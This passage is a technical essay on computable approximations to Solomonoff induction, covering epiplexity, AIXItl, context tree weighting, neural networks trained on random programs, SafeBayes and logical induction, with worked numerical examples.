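The length of P* is the source's epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, and the expected log loss of P* is the source's time-bounded entropy. A million fair coin tosses have an entropy of a million bits but an epiplexity of only a few bits, which encode the instruction to treat every string as equally likely. A source that chooses at random between printing 0101... and printing 1010... has low epiplexity and low entropy.

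For a secure generator, the time-bounded entropy is provably almost the full length of the output, while the epiplexity stays close to a small constant. An observer limited to polynomial time sees only noise in the output and can learn nothing from it.

This depends on the seed being random. If the source always used the same seed, P* could contain the generator's code and that seed, which would take about 2,128 bits of program and reduce the entropy to zero. The definition limits how long P* can run, but not how long it takes to find P*. Search time counts only when P* has to do the searching itself, as it does for a seed it has never seen.

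Nobody can search all programs for P*, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. They count training time as part of the time limit, so the limit covers finding a model as well as running it. A crude estimate of epiplexity is the area between the network's loss curve during training and its final loss, because a network that keeps improving for a long time has absorbed a lot of information. A more careful method trains a second network to imitate the first and counts the bits needed to describe the imitation. The crude estimates are usually several times larger, though the two methods tend to rank data sets similarly.

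The clearest experiments use cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off and change according to the states of their neighbours. A network sees a random row of 64 cells and must predict the row after 48 steps. The programs that generate the rows are almost identical, since each contains an eight-entry table, but the results differ greatly.

| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training |
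|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low | the loss quickly reaches its minimum |
| 30 | at its maximum | almost none | no progress |
| 54 | medium | high | slow, continuing progress |

Rule 30 behaves like a small version of the generator. A few lines of code compute the answer exactly from the row the network is given, yet the networks learned nothing. That result holds for these networks and training budgets, but a predictor that tried all 256 rules of this type on the data would identify rule 30 at once.

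Another experiment directly measured how much computation the search takes. The researchers applied rule 30 for four steps to rows of 32 cells and hid the first h cells of the starting row. To predict the result, the network has to infer the hidden cells from the part of the result it has already seen. Its loss eventually reached the best possible value of h bits, but the computation needed to get there grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network had learned to try all 2^h possibilities and eliminate those that don't fit. Inferring a generator's seed is the same problem with 128 hidden bits.

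Recovering hidden information doesn't always take so much computation. In a third experiment, the source was a random process with eight symbols, in which the current symbol determines the probabilities for the next one. The network was given some of these probabilities and had to estimate the rest by counting which symbols followed which. It learned both to use the given probabilities and to estimate the missing ones, and it reached the theoretical minimum loss. Epiplexity was highest when the network had to combine the two methods, even though the program that generated the data does no counting.

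The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. It is easy to work out the position from the moves but hard to guess the moves from the position. Putting the position first gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. Networks trained on that order were better at judging which side was ahead and about equally good at chess puzzles. Shannon entropy does not change with the order, and Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a small term.

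A predictor with a smaller compute budget may need a longer hypothesis. The short solution for rule 54 is to simulate every step, which takes more computation than some of the networks had. Those networks instead learned a growing collection of facts about the patterns that move along the row and what happens when they collide. Their epiplexity rose with the budget until a network designed to work step by step had enough computation to run the full simulation. The best description then suddenly became much shorter. At the lower budgets, a predictor that kept only short hypotheses would have missed the useful ones.

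Finzi and colleagues expect such a drop to be rare for natural data, where the simulation would have to start from basic physics. They also estimated the epiplexity of text, chess games and small colour images, using networks with up to 160 million parameters. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, although the images contained the most information in total. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total in every case, and more than 99% of the information in the images counted as random. That randomness may include both real noise and the output of short programs that the networks had no practical way to find.

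## Resource-limited universal predictors that have been designed and tested

A predictor can make forecasts without finding every short program. Cryptography may make some patterns infeasible to find, but a predictor can still search for as long as its computing budget allows, or use only hypotheses that it can evaluate quickly. Researchers have designed predictors of both kinds, and each lacks some of M's guarantees.

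### Solomonoff's search under a deadline

Solomonoff's practical proposal keeps the full range of programs but limits the time spent searching them. The predictor uses its allotted time to look for programs that reproduce the data, then gives each one it finds a weight of 2^(−length) and predicts with the weighted mixture. If it finds only two programs, a 40-bit one that continues the data with a 0 and a 43-bit one that continues it with a 1, the odds on a 0 are 8 to 1.

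He built a deadline into the method because every practical forecast has one. He didn't restrict the hypotheses, because a restriction would permanently prevent the method from finding some regularities, whereas a search limited only by time can always be extended.

Solomonoff compared choosing which code to test first to choosing among bets that have the same prize but different prices and chances of winning. A gambler who wants to win as cheaply as possible should start with the bet that offers the highest chance of winning per dollar. Suppose code A has one chance in 1,000 of being right and takes a second to test, while code B has one chance in 100 and takes a minute. B is ten times as probable but takes sixty times as long, so A offers more chance per second and the predictor should test it first.

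A code's running time is usually unknown in advance, so the predictor uses Levin's schedule, which finds a code with probability p that needs t steps after about t/p steps. Solomonoff called t/p the "conceptual jump size" of a problem and proposed teaching a machine through a series of problems in which no jump is too large.

After each solved problem, the machine raises the probability of the pieces of code that worked. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* uses the same formula for search time to explain why this helps. If a routine keeps appearing in successful programs, giving it a short name makes every program that uses it shorter and easier to find. Suppose a 60-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps contains a 25-bit routine. At 10^18 steps a second, finding the program takes about two weeks. Giving the routine a 5-bit name shortens the program to 40 bits and cuts the search to about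 a second.

The names also make other programs longer. A 5-bit name takes up 1/32 of the probability at each point where it could appear, which adds about 0.05 bits to every other instruction. If a large library of names takes up half of the probability, every other instruction becomes one bit longer, and a program with 20 such instructions takes about a million times as long to find. Experience therefore speeds up the search only if future problems resemble past ones.

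The predictor forecasts only with the codes it has found by the deadline, so the method gives no guarantee about the others.

### AIXItl and the role of proofs

Marcus Hutter's AIXItl limits both the length and running time of programs. It is a version of AIXI, his theoretical agent that acts as well as predicts. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that might be producing the observations and rewards, weights each by 2^(−length), and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Like M, AIXI is uncomputable.

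The simplest way to make the universal agent computable is to keep only environment programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* estimates that this limited agent needs about 2^l times the computation of an agent that already knows its environment, because it has to evaluate about 2^l programs.

AIXItl instead applies the same two limits to whole agents, which are its hypotheses. It aims to do at least as well as every agent program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says that the best conceivable agent would achieve this in t steps per cycle itself, but that such an agent may not exist, just as no mixture of all the measures computable within a time limit can be computed within that limit.

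In each cycle, AIXItl runs all the eligible programs. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To keep programs from winning by overestimating their reward, AIXItl admits a program only if there is a proof that its estimates never exceed its expected reward under the universal mixture. The mixture is uncomputable, but such proofs can still exist for programs with conservative estimates.

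*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes how AIXItl finds these proofs. Before the first cycle, AIXItl goes through every string up to length P, keeps those that are valid proofs about some program, and discards programs longer than l bits. This takes on the order of P² · 2^P steps. Each cycle then takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, since there are about 2^l programs and each may run for t steps.

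If l is 50 bits and t is a million steps, a cycle takes about 10^21 steps, or 19 minutes at 10^18 steps a second. The preparation takes far longer, because checking all proofs of up to 1,000 bits (only 125 characters of text) would take about 10^307 steps.

AIXItl guarantees that its action always comes with a proven claim at least as high as that of any eligible program. A program that performs extremely well may never determine an action if it has no short proof or underestimates its own performance. Hutter's search for the fastest provably correct program has a similar limitation because it also relies on proofs. AIXItl remains theoretical, since no one could run it with useful values of l and P.

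### Context tree weighting

AIXItl is slow because it runs unrelated programs separately. Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, uses a much narrower class of hypotheses that share nearly all their computation, so it can calculate the exact mixture over the whole class with only a few operations per bit. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes the algorithm in detail and extends it to agents.

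Each hypothesis is a tree that determines how many of the latest bits affect the next one. For example, in one tree, if the last bit was a 1, the next bit is a toss of coin A. If the last bit was a 0, the bit before it also matters, and the next bit is a toss of coin B if that earlier bit was a 1 and of coin C if it was a 0. The coins may be biased, and the predictor isn't given the biases in advance.

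The depth D is the largest number of past bits that any tree can use. With a depth of 3, there are 26 possible trees. A tree either uses no past bits, or it splits on the last bit and continues on each side with one of the 5 trees possible at depth 2, which makes 1 + 5 · 5 = 26.

A short code determines each tree's prior weight. The code has a 1 wherever the tree splits and a 0 wherever it stops, except at the maximum depth, where it has to stop and so no digit is needed. The tree with coins A, B and C has the five-digit code 10100, so its weight is 2^(−5), or 1/32. The tree that uses no past bits has the code 0 and a weight of 1/2. The tree that always looks back three bits has seven splits and a weight of 1/128. The weights of all 26 trees add up to 1.

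The predictor estimates each coin's bias with a rule much like Laplace's. If a 0s and b 1s have followed a given context, the probability of another 1 in that context is

(b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1).

The product of these probabilities is the probability of all the bits that followed the context, assuming they were tosses of a single coin. It is called the KT estimate, after Krichevsky and Trofimov.

To combine the trees, the algorithm keeps counts for every context of up to three bits. There are 15 such contexts, including the empty one, and they form the nodes of one large tree. At each node, the algorithm averages two explanations of the bits that followed that context. Either they all came from one coin, or the next bit further back matters and the two child nodes should explain them separately:

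P(node) = 1/2 · KT(node) + 1/2 · P(first child) · P(second child).

Nodes at depth 3 have no children, so P(node) is just the KT estimate. The value at the top of the tree is the mixture's probability for the whole record.

This gives the exact sum over all 26 trees because of the distributive law. The value at each of the top node's two children is a weighted sum of 5 terms, one for each smaller tree. A single multiplication of these two sums produces all 25 pairs, and the top node's own coin is the 26th term. The factors of 1/2 multiply to give each tree its prior weight.

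If the last three bits were 010, a new bit adds to the counts for only four contexts: the empty one, 0, 10 and 010. The algorithm updates those four nodes from the bottom up and leaves the other 11 unchanged. In general, it updates D + 1 nodes per bit, while the number of trees grows extremely fast with D.

| Depth | Trees in the mixture | Nodes updated per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
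| 3 | 26 | 4 |
| 6 | about 210 billion | 7 |
| 10 | about 10^181 | 11 |

Suppose a predictor of depth 3 receives the initial bits 010 and then 10101010. The last eight bits contain four 0s and four 1s, so the KT estimate at the top node gives them a probability of about 0.0011. Because the bits alternate, splitting on the previous bit produces two groups of four identical bits. Each group has a probability of 0.273, and the product is 0.075. The tree that ignores the past keeps only 1.4% of the weight, and the predictor gives an 89% probability that the next bit is 1, compared with 50% from counting alone.

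These hypotheses cover a much wider range of code lengths than blind enumeration could reach. At depth 10, the tree that always looks back ten bits has a code of 1,023 bits. The algorithm includes it at exactly its proper weight of 2^(−1,023), and accounts for it and all the other trees by updating 11 nodes for each bit of data. A predictor with limited computation can therefore include hypotheses with long descriptions if the hypotheses share enough structure.

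The predictor's regret relative to any tree with the best possible biases is at most the length of the tree's code plus, for each coin, one bit and roughly half the base-2 logarithm of the number of tosses. For the tree with coins A, B and C, the bound is about 36 bits after a million observations. It holds for any data. The predictor also computes its forecasts exactly, so they aren't missing any weight.

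In exchange, the predictor loses nearly all of M's generality. Like Carnap's restriction, a fixed depth rules out Putnam's pattern of prime-numbered positions, so context tree weighting would keep losing bits at the primes no matter how long the sequence was.

### An agent built on context trees

Veness and colleagues used context trees to build what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. They had to replace AIXI's mixture over all programs and its search through all possible futures, which are uncomputable or intractable.

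For the mixture, they encode each observation and reward as bits and give each bit position its own context tree. The agent's past actions are part of the context, but the trees don't predict them, since the agent chooses them. The trees for later bits can also use the earlier bits of the same observation. Because the algorithm treats the positions independently, the mixture over all combinations of trees is the product of the separate mixtures.

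Planning is harder because 4 actions and 16 possible combinations of observation and reward give 64 outcomes per cycle, and about 10^18 futures over ten cycles. The agent samples some of these futures from its mixture. It samples actions that have done well so far more often, but still tries the others occasionally. Computer Go programs of the time used similar methods. If the agent's model is right, the probability of choosing an inferior action goes to zero as the number of samples grows.

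The model can be right only if the probabilities of what happens next depend on just a limited number of recent cycles, in a way that doesn't change over time. Environments like this include many textbook problems in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, but they are a tiny part of the class that AIXI considers.

The tests, reported in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2011, used small problems with randomness and hidden information. They included a maze in which different places look alike, noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pacman in which the player sees only part of the board. The agent started without the rules of any game and learned to play most of the small ones nearly as well as possible. It also improved at Pacman but fell well short of good play. These tasks are very easy by the standards of 2026, but the results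 showed that designers could build a working program from a theory defined with an uncomputable mixture by replacing the mixture with one they could calculate.

### Networks trained on random programs

Context tree weighting is efficient because people found an algebraic shortcut for one class of hypotheses. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to get neural networks to find shortcuts for programs in general. They generated data by running random programs and trained the networks to predict the next symbol of the output.

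To see why this should lead to Solomonoff's forecasts, suppose a million random programs each print a sequence. If 1,000 of the sequences begin with x and 900 of those continue with a 0, a network minimises its log loss on them by giving 0 a probability of 90% after x. As the number of sequences grows, this fraction approaches the forecast of a mixture that weights programs by how often the procedure generates them. If the programs were fair random bits with no limits on time or length, the mixture would be M, rescaled so that the next symbol's probabilities add up to 1.

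The trainers only have to run programs to produce the training strings. Because almost no long string appears twice in the training data, the network has to infer, at least approximately, which programs could have printed a given string. It learns to do this during training, and each forecast afterwards takes a fixed amount of computation.

The experiments used a simple programming language with seven instructions. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Most random programs are uninteresting, so Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the sampling to favour interesting ones, which raised their share by a factor of 137. They proved that the unlimited mixture remains universal after such a change as long as every program can still occur. Each network trained for 500,000 rounds on batches of 128 sequences, or up to 16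 billion symbols in total.

They trained five kinds of network in three sizes. The two most relevant here are transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that carries a limited memory from one symbol to the next.

In the most informative test, Grau-Moya and colleagues generated sequences from random context trees of depth up to 24 rather than from random programs. Context tree weighting gives the best possible forecasts for these sequences. On sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformer matched that optimum and the largest LSTM came very close. A general-purpose network had therefore learned to forecast as an exact mixture over a very large class of trees does, without being given the algorithm. On sequences of 1,024 bits, four times as long as those in training, the LSTMs still did well but the transformers failed.

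Nobody can calculate the best possible forecasts for sequences printed by random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared each network's log loss with an upper bound on the ideal loss. To calculate the bound, they took the program that had printed the sequence, removed instructions that had no effect, and used the shortened program's prior probability. All the networks had a lower loss than the bound, and larger networks did better. This is a real achievement because the networks weren't given the programs. But the bound is loose, because it includes only one program for each sequence, while the mixture adds up all the programs that print it. The results therefore don't show how close the networks came to the ideal.

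The networks lost more on sequences from longer programs, as M's regret bound would suggest. Transformers trained only on random programs were slightly more accurate than guessing on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. LSTMs transferred best to the context-tree sequences.

Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the networks are universal in the way Solomonoff's method is. The convergence proof assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent the mixture, and a training method that finds the right weights. A trained network also has a fixed size and does a fixed amount of computation per symbol. To imitate 1,000-step programs, it would need about 1,000 layers unless it learned a shorter way to compute the same results.

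Li and Teng proved that a network that only comes close to the mixture can do badly on rare sources. They also studied the case where the sources at test time differ from those in training. If a family of sources has a total prior weight of 2^(−30) and the network's average log loss is within 0.01 bits of the mixture's, the bound on the network's extra squared error on that family is of order 10 million. If 1% of the training sequences instead come from that family and the network reaches the same average accuracy, the bound is of order 10.

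The theorem supports mixing real data with the output of random programs, because random programs alone give most human tasks hardly any weight. It also means that the choice of universal machine matters more for a trained network than for M. If two machines assign description lengths that differ by up to c bits, M's bounds shift by c bits, but the network's approximation error may grow by a factor of 4^c, which is about a million when c is 10.

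With a finite number of training sequences, a network may also give zero probability to something it has never encountered, which makes its expected log loss infinite. Li and Teng prove that the expected squared error is still bounded, and that the part due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of sequences grows. They assume that the test sequences are no longer than the training sequences. Guarantees for longer sequences, on which the transformers failed in the 2024 experiments, remain an open problem.

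### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Language models also train on log loss over very varied data, so several researchers have suggested that they approximate universal induction without being designed to. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. They argue that predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across many tasks implicitly trains a network to infer the task from its context, to an extent that depends on how rich the training data are.

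Wan and Mei (2025) go further in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claiming to have proved that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior and that the trained model's forecasts approximate those of Solomonoff induction.

Wan and Mei's proof turns a language model into a set of programs. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, because arithmetic coding, a standard method, gives likely texts short codes. A program that prints the text therefore needs the model's weights, the compressed text, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed for generating whatever comes next. Wan and Mei then build the weights into the universal machine, so they no longer count towards the program's length.

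Adding up 2^(−length) over these programs, one for each seed, gives another prior, which Wan and Mei write as M̄. It can never exceed M, because M sums over all programs. Better training shortens the compressed texts and so raises M̄. Wan and Mei also show that M̄'s forecast for the next token is the language model's forecast multiplied by a factor that is the same for every token, so the two forecasts match once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

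The last step is nearly circular, because M̄ consists of programs built from the language model and so makes the model's forecasts. The proof shows that M̄ lies below M and rises during training, but it doesn't establish the important claim, that M̄ gets close to M. The same construction with Laplace's rule in place of the language model would also give a prior that lies below M. By Putnam's argument, M learns some computable sequences that the language model never will.

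Building the weights into the machine also leaves most of the description out of the program length. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes 112 billion bits, which on an ordinary universal machine would count towards the length of every program. Further training also changes the machine, so M, the prior that M̄ is supposed to approach, keeps changing.

A model's weights can take up more space than the model saves by compressing data. The Hutter Prize rewards programs that losslessly compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, and a model with a billion 16-bit weights would take up twice as much space as the original file. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, report that large pretrained models compress data very well, but do worse than standard compression programs once the model's size is counted. They therefore trained small transformers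 on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio to find model sizes that could compete with those programs.

Those small models could learn to compress several kinds of data well, but Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found that they generally did poorly on kinds missing from their training. A universal predictor should be able to adapt to any kind of data. Large models transfer better, though their weights take up far more space.

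A predictor can avoid storing trained weights by learning from the data it has to predict. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the leading entry for the Hutter Prize is a variant of CMIX, a compressor that combines many neural networks' forecasts of each bit. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a network meant to approximate the best possible compression of visual puzzles, without earlier training on other data. Both approaches shorten the total description but need more computation when they predict.

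A network that compresses natural text well, and so has low log loss, has probably found many regularities. But it could do this with a weighting of programs very different from the 2^(−length) in Solomonoff's theory. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that a compressor can exploit statistical regularities without coming close to the length of the shortest program. For example, an ordinary compressor needs about 3.3 million bits for a million decimal digits of π, although a short program prints them.

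Wan and Mei also ran an experiment in which they gave language models a few worked examples before asking them to classify text messages as spam, identify emotions or sort news stories. Examples improved accuracy more when the model had little confidence in the right answer than when it was already confident, especially for smaller models. This may be useful, but it hardly tests the theorem, since almost any theory of learning would predict that learners gain more from examples they haven't yet mastered.

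## Predicting when the true process is too costly to compute

The predictors people have built consider far fewer hypotheses than M does, so the process that generates their data usually isn't among those hypotheses. Low regret relative to them then guarantees little, because they may all predict poorly.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give an example in which a predictor starts with equal weights on two hypotheses about a coin. The first is that it lands heads 20% of the time, and the second is that it lands heads 80% of the time. The coin is actually fair, so both are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds on the second hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 100 in about a third of cases, and the predictor then favours one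 hypothesis by at least 2^200 to 1.

If there are exactly 100 more heads than tails, the predictor loses about 13,120 bits, while predicting even odds on every toss would have lost 10,000. By the bound, the predictor's regret relative to the better of its two hypotheses is still at most 1 bit.

A missing hypothesis can also slow learning when one of the remaining hypotheses is clearly better. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the 80% hypothesis is closer than the 20% hypothesis, but after 50 tosses the predictor still has about a 10% chance of favouring the 20% hypothesis. If the 80% hypothesis were true, that chance would be about 2 in 100,000.

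### Low log loss and bad guesses

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment used linear regression, in which a predictor learns a formula for calculating a number Y from other numbers, called inputs. The true formula was a tenth of the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise. The predictor considered formulas with up to 50 inputs, and in all its hypotheses the noise had the same spread everywhere. This was false, because about half of the observations had no noise, with Y and every input equal to 0, and the rest had twice the usual noise variance.

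Although the noiseless points fit the true formula perfectly, they led the predictor to move its weight to formulas with far too many inputs. Over the first 100 observations, its expected squared error was about three times that of the best formula on its list, and it was overconfident about its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer when the list included formulas with up to 100 inputs. When the noise really was the same everywhere, the predictor did very well, and the extra inputs did no harm.

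The predictor's log loss stayed within its guarantee throughout. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that a mixture can behave quite differently from every hypothesis in it. A likely reason in this experiment is that complicated formulas all agree when the inputs are 0 and disagree elsewhere, so their average is a narrow distribution at 0 and a wide one elsewhere. This average resembles the real noise better than any single hypothesis can, which gives the mixture a low log loss, but the centre of its forecast is a poor guess at Y.

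If only log loss matters, they see no reason to change the method. For a predictor that needs good single guesses, they propose SafeBayes, which raises each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 so that the weights respond more slowly to data. When η is 0.4, evidence that would normally favour one hypothesis by 10 bits favours it by only 4.

SafeBayes chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it adds up the expected log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current weights before each observation, and it picks the value with the lowest total. The total is high when the weight is spread over hypotheses that disagree, even if their mixture predicts well. Choosing η by the mixture's own log loss doesn't work, because that criterion tends to favor values close to 1. SafeBayes takes more computation, since each candidate value needs its own pass through the data, and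 the main experiment tried 25 values.

SafeBayes did far better than ordinary updating in the experiment with uneven noise, and in the main comparison it was only slightly worse when the hypotheses included the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause trouble and that the effect needs further study on real data. SafeBayes makes the predictor slower to commit to the usable hypotheses, which is sensible if all of them are wrong, but it can't make an unusable hypothesis usable.

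### Useful models that make mistakes

A predictor can also do better by accepting hypotheses that are partly wrong, because with limited computation it may find no program that reproduces its past observations exactly. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* points out that people get around this by ignoring most of their data and using models that have made mistakes about the past.

Such a model can work because it is a coarse-graining of the true process, meaning that it tracks only some of the process's properties. Suppose a program starts with the number 347 and repeatedly squares it. After 60 squarings, the number has about 3 × 10^18 digits, and writing it out takes at least that many computing steps. But the last two digits of a square depend only on the last two digits of the number being squared, so a tiny program can track them forever: 47, 09, 81, 61, 21, 41, 81 and so on.

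A program that kept the first two digits instead would soon fail, because each squaring roughly doubles the relative error. After about six steps, even the first digit would be a guess. The earlier program also keeps only two digits, yet it is always right. Manfred makes the same point about hurricanes, whose routes can change greatly with a small difference in starting conditions. The amount of information a model discards is a poor guide to its accuracy, so the predictor has to learn that accuracy from the record.

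Manfred suggests measuring a model's mistakes in bits. One can turn any imperfect model into an exact program by adding a list of corrections. Suppose the record has 10,000 bits and a 200-bit model gets 5% of them wrong. With an efficient code, each wrong bit costs log2(1/0.05), or about 4.32 bits, and each right one costs log2(1/0.95), or about 0.074 bits. The 500 errors and 9,500 correct predictions therefore cost about 2,864 bits, which brings the total to 3,064. (Manfred's own formula gives only 2,161 bits of corrections if one divides the record into chunks of 20 bits. That is too low, because it doesn't allow for some chunks having more errors than others.)

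The length of the corrections in bits exactly equals the log loss of a predictor that is 95% confident in the model's predictions. M already includes the corrected programs, so it gives weight to approximate models without any change to the theory. A program in which the model's next prediction is right is about 4.25 bits shorter than one that has to correct it, which gives odds of 19 to 1 in favor of the model's prediction.

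Suppose there is also an exact model of 1,000 bits, which needs 2^60 steps, and a 400-bit model with 2% errors, which needs 2^45.

| Hypothesis | Steps needed | Length | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | very few | a few bits | 10,000 bits | about 10,000 bits |
| Model with 5% errors | 2^20 | 200 bits | 2,864 bits | 3,064 bits |
| Model with 2% errors | 2^45 | 400 bits | 1,414 bits | 1,814 bits |
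| Exact model | 2^60 | 1,000 bits | none | 1,000 bits |

M gives the exact model far more weight than the alternatives. So does a speed prior with a logarithmic time penalty, which adds only 60 bits to the exact model's total. But a predictor with 2^40 steps can't compute the exact model's forecast and has to use the model with 5% errors. Its lack of computing power adds 2,064 bits to its total. With 2^45 steps, it could use the 400-bit model, which would reduce the added bits to 814.

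The disadvantage of using an inexact model depends on the length of the record. For a million bits, the model with 5% errors would need about 286,000 bits more than the exact one. For 1,000 bits, the three models' totals would be 486, 541 and 1,000 bits, so even a predictor with unlimited computing power should prefer the crudest model. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* describes it as odd that a simple model that is certainly wrong can be better than a complicated one that has been right so far. This happens because a short record doesn't contain enough evidence to make up for the complicated model's longer description.

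A predictor that can use approximations doesn't have to be able to run the true process or anything equivalent to it, which makes the demand for usable hypotheses much easier to meet. But Manfred notes that if a predictor has learned the laws of physics and then uses a cruder model for a complicated machine, it should still believe that the machine obeys those laws. Weights based on forecasts alone don't express that belief, so the difference between using a hypothesis and believing it remains a problem here too.

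### When the process is known but slow

The predictor in the last example might even have the exact model's code and lack only the time to run it. It would be uncertain about the output of a computation it can fully describe, which is known as logical uncertainty. Manfred's example is a program that computes the last digit of the googolth (10^100th) prime number. No existing computer can finish the calculation, but a sensible predictor can still give 1, 3, 7 and 9 a probability of 25% each, because no large prime ends in any other digit.

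Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A conclusion must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

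One way to study the problem is to look for a version of Solomonoff induction with a time limit. The predictor receives the code of a program E and a number n, and must give the probability that E outputs 1 on input n. The predictor may take about A(n)² steps, where A is some fast-growing function. Its competitors are all the predictors that take about A(n) steps. The problem has three settings, which differ in how slow E may be.

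| Setting | Time E takes on input n | Progress before logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most A(n + 1) steps | nearly solved |
| 2 | any finite number of steps | partial, and one valuable property is provably impossible |
| 3 | possibly forever, but only inputs on which E halts count | unclear how much harder it is than setting 2 |

Suppose A(n) is 2^(3^n). For the third question, the predictor has about 2^54 steps, while E may need up to 2^81, so the predictor can't simply run E. By the fourth question, it has about 2^162 steps, which is enough to compute all the earlier answers. In the first setting, the predictor can therefore always check its past forecasts against the correct answers. An algorithm called subsequence induction uses this feedback to do at least as well as the competitors. But in most real problems, some answers aren't available before the next question.

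In the second setting, the answers may arrive much later. Suppose E gives the same answer to 1,000 questions in a row, and the predictor can't compute that answer until after the last one. If it gives the wrong answer a probability of 90% each time, it loses about 3,322 bits over the 1,000 questions. In the first setting, it could have corrected this mistake after one question.

In the third setting, which covers mathematics, E could output 1 for statements that have a proof, output 0 for those that have a disproof, and run forever on the rest. In all three settings, E can't be used by the time the forecast is due, and the predictor only has to do about as well as methods that are fast enough to use.

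### Traders instead of hypotheses

Garrabrant and colleagues approached logical uncertainty differently, by treating the predictor's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 70 cents. Each day, a slow process of deduction adds newly proved statements to a list, and the predictor revises its prices.

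A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would occur under some assignment of truth and falsehood that the proofs haven't yet ruled out. A predictor is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time exploits the market.

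For example, suppose the market always sells shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day has risked at most $5 by then and gains 50 cents a day forever afterwards, so a logical inductor can't leave the price at 50 cents.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two statements is true, but no proof of either one alone. If their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5, and the shares will be worth at least $10 whichever statement is true. The trader doesn't need a view about which statement is true, or a model of the world.

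This changes what has to be usable, because in a market only the traders have to be fast. A slow process can influence the prices if some fast trader detects a pattern in its output. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that the polynomial limit isn't essential. A stricter limit would let a logical inductor run faster but learn fewer patterns.

A logical inductor can learn to trust a pattern long before it can check each case. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. For each input n, the statement "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but proving it requires running the program. If the price of the nth statement on day n were repeatedly below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the program to finish, collect $1, and repeat. The prices must therefore rise towards $1, so the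 inductor eventually gives the nth statement a high probability by day n, even if the proof will take until day 2^n.

When no quick method can find a pattern, the predictor learns the frequencies instead. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor eventually assigns each one a probability of about 10% of being a 7.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm combines more and more traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders into a single firm. Each trader gets several fixed budgets, and its trades get less weight the later it is on the list and the larger the budget. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

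Such prices always exist because the traders have to respond smoothly to small changes in price. Without this rule, no price would work for a statement like "this statement's price is below 50 cents", which resembles Putnam's diagonal construction. Traders would buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above. If they respond smoothly, there is a price close to 50 cents at which they neither buy nor sell.

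The guarantees are about what happens eventually, so they are little help with any particular deadline. Trader number 40 with a budget of $1 has a weight of 2^(−41) in the firm. Even if the algorithm holds the firm's total gain to about a dollar, this trader could make trillions of dollars before the prices had to change. At a dollar a day, that would take billions of years. This is only an upper limit, and the prices may improve much sooner.

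No better algorithm could remove the problem entirely. If we could compute, for every provable statement, a day after which a logical inductor's probability for it would stay above 99%, and do the same for 99.9% and so on, we could tell whether any given statement is provable. A logical inductor never becomes certain of an unprovable statement, so its probability would fall short of one of these levels after the computed day. But no algorithm can tell which statements are provable in a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It is most useful as an account of what good reasoning with limited computation could mean.

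### Hypotheses about part of the data

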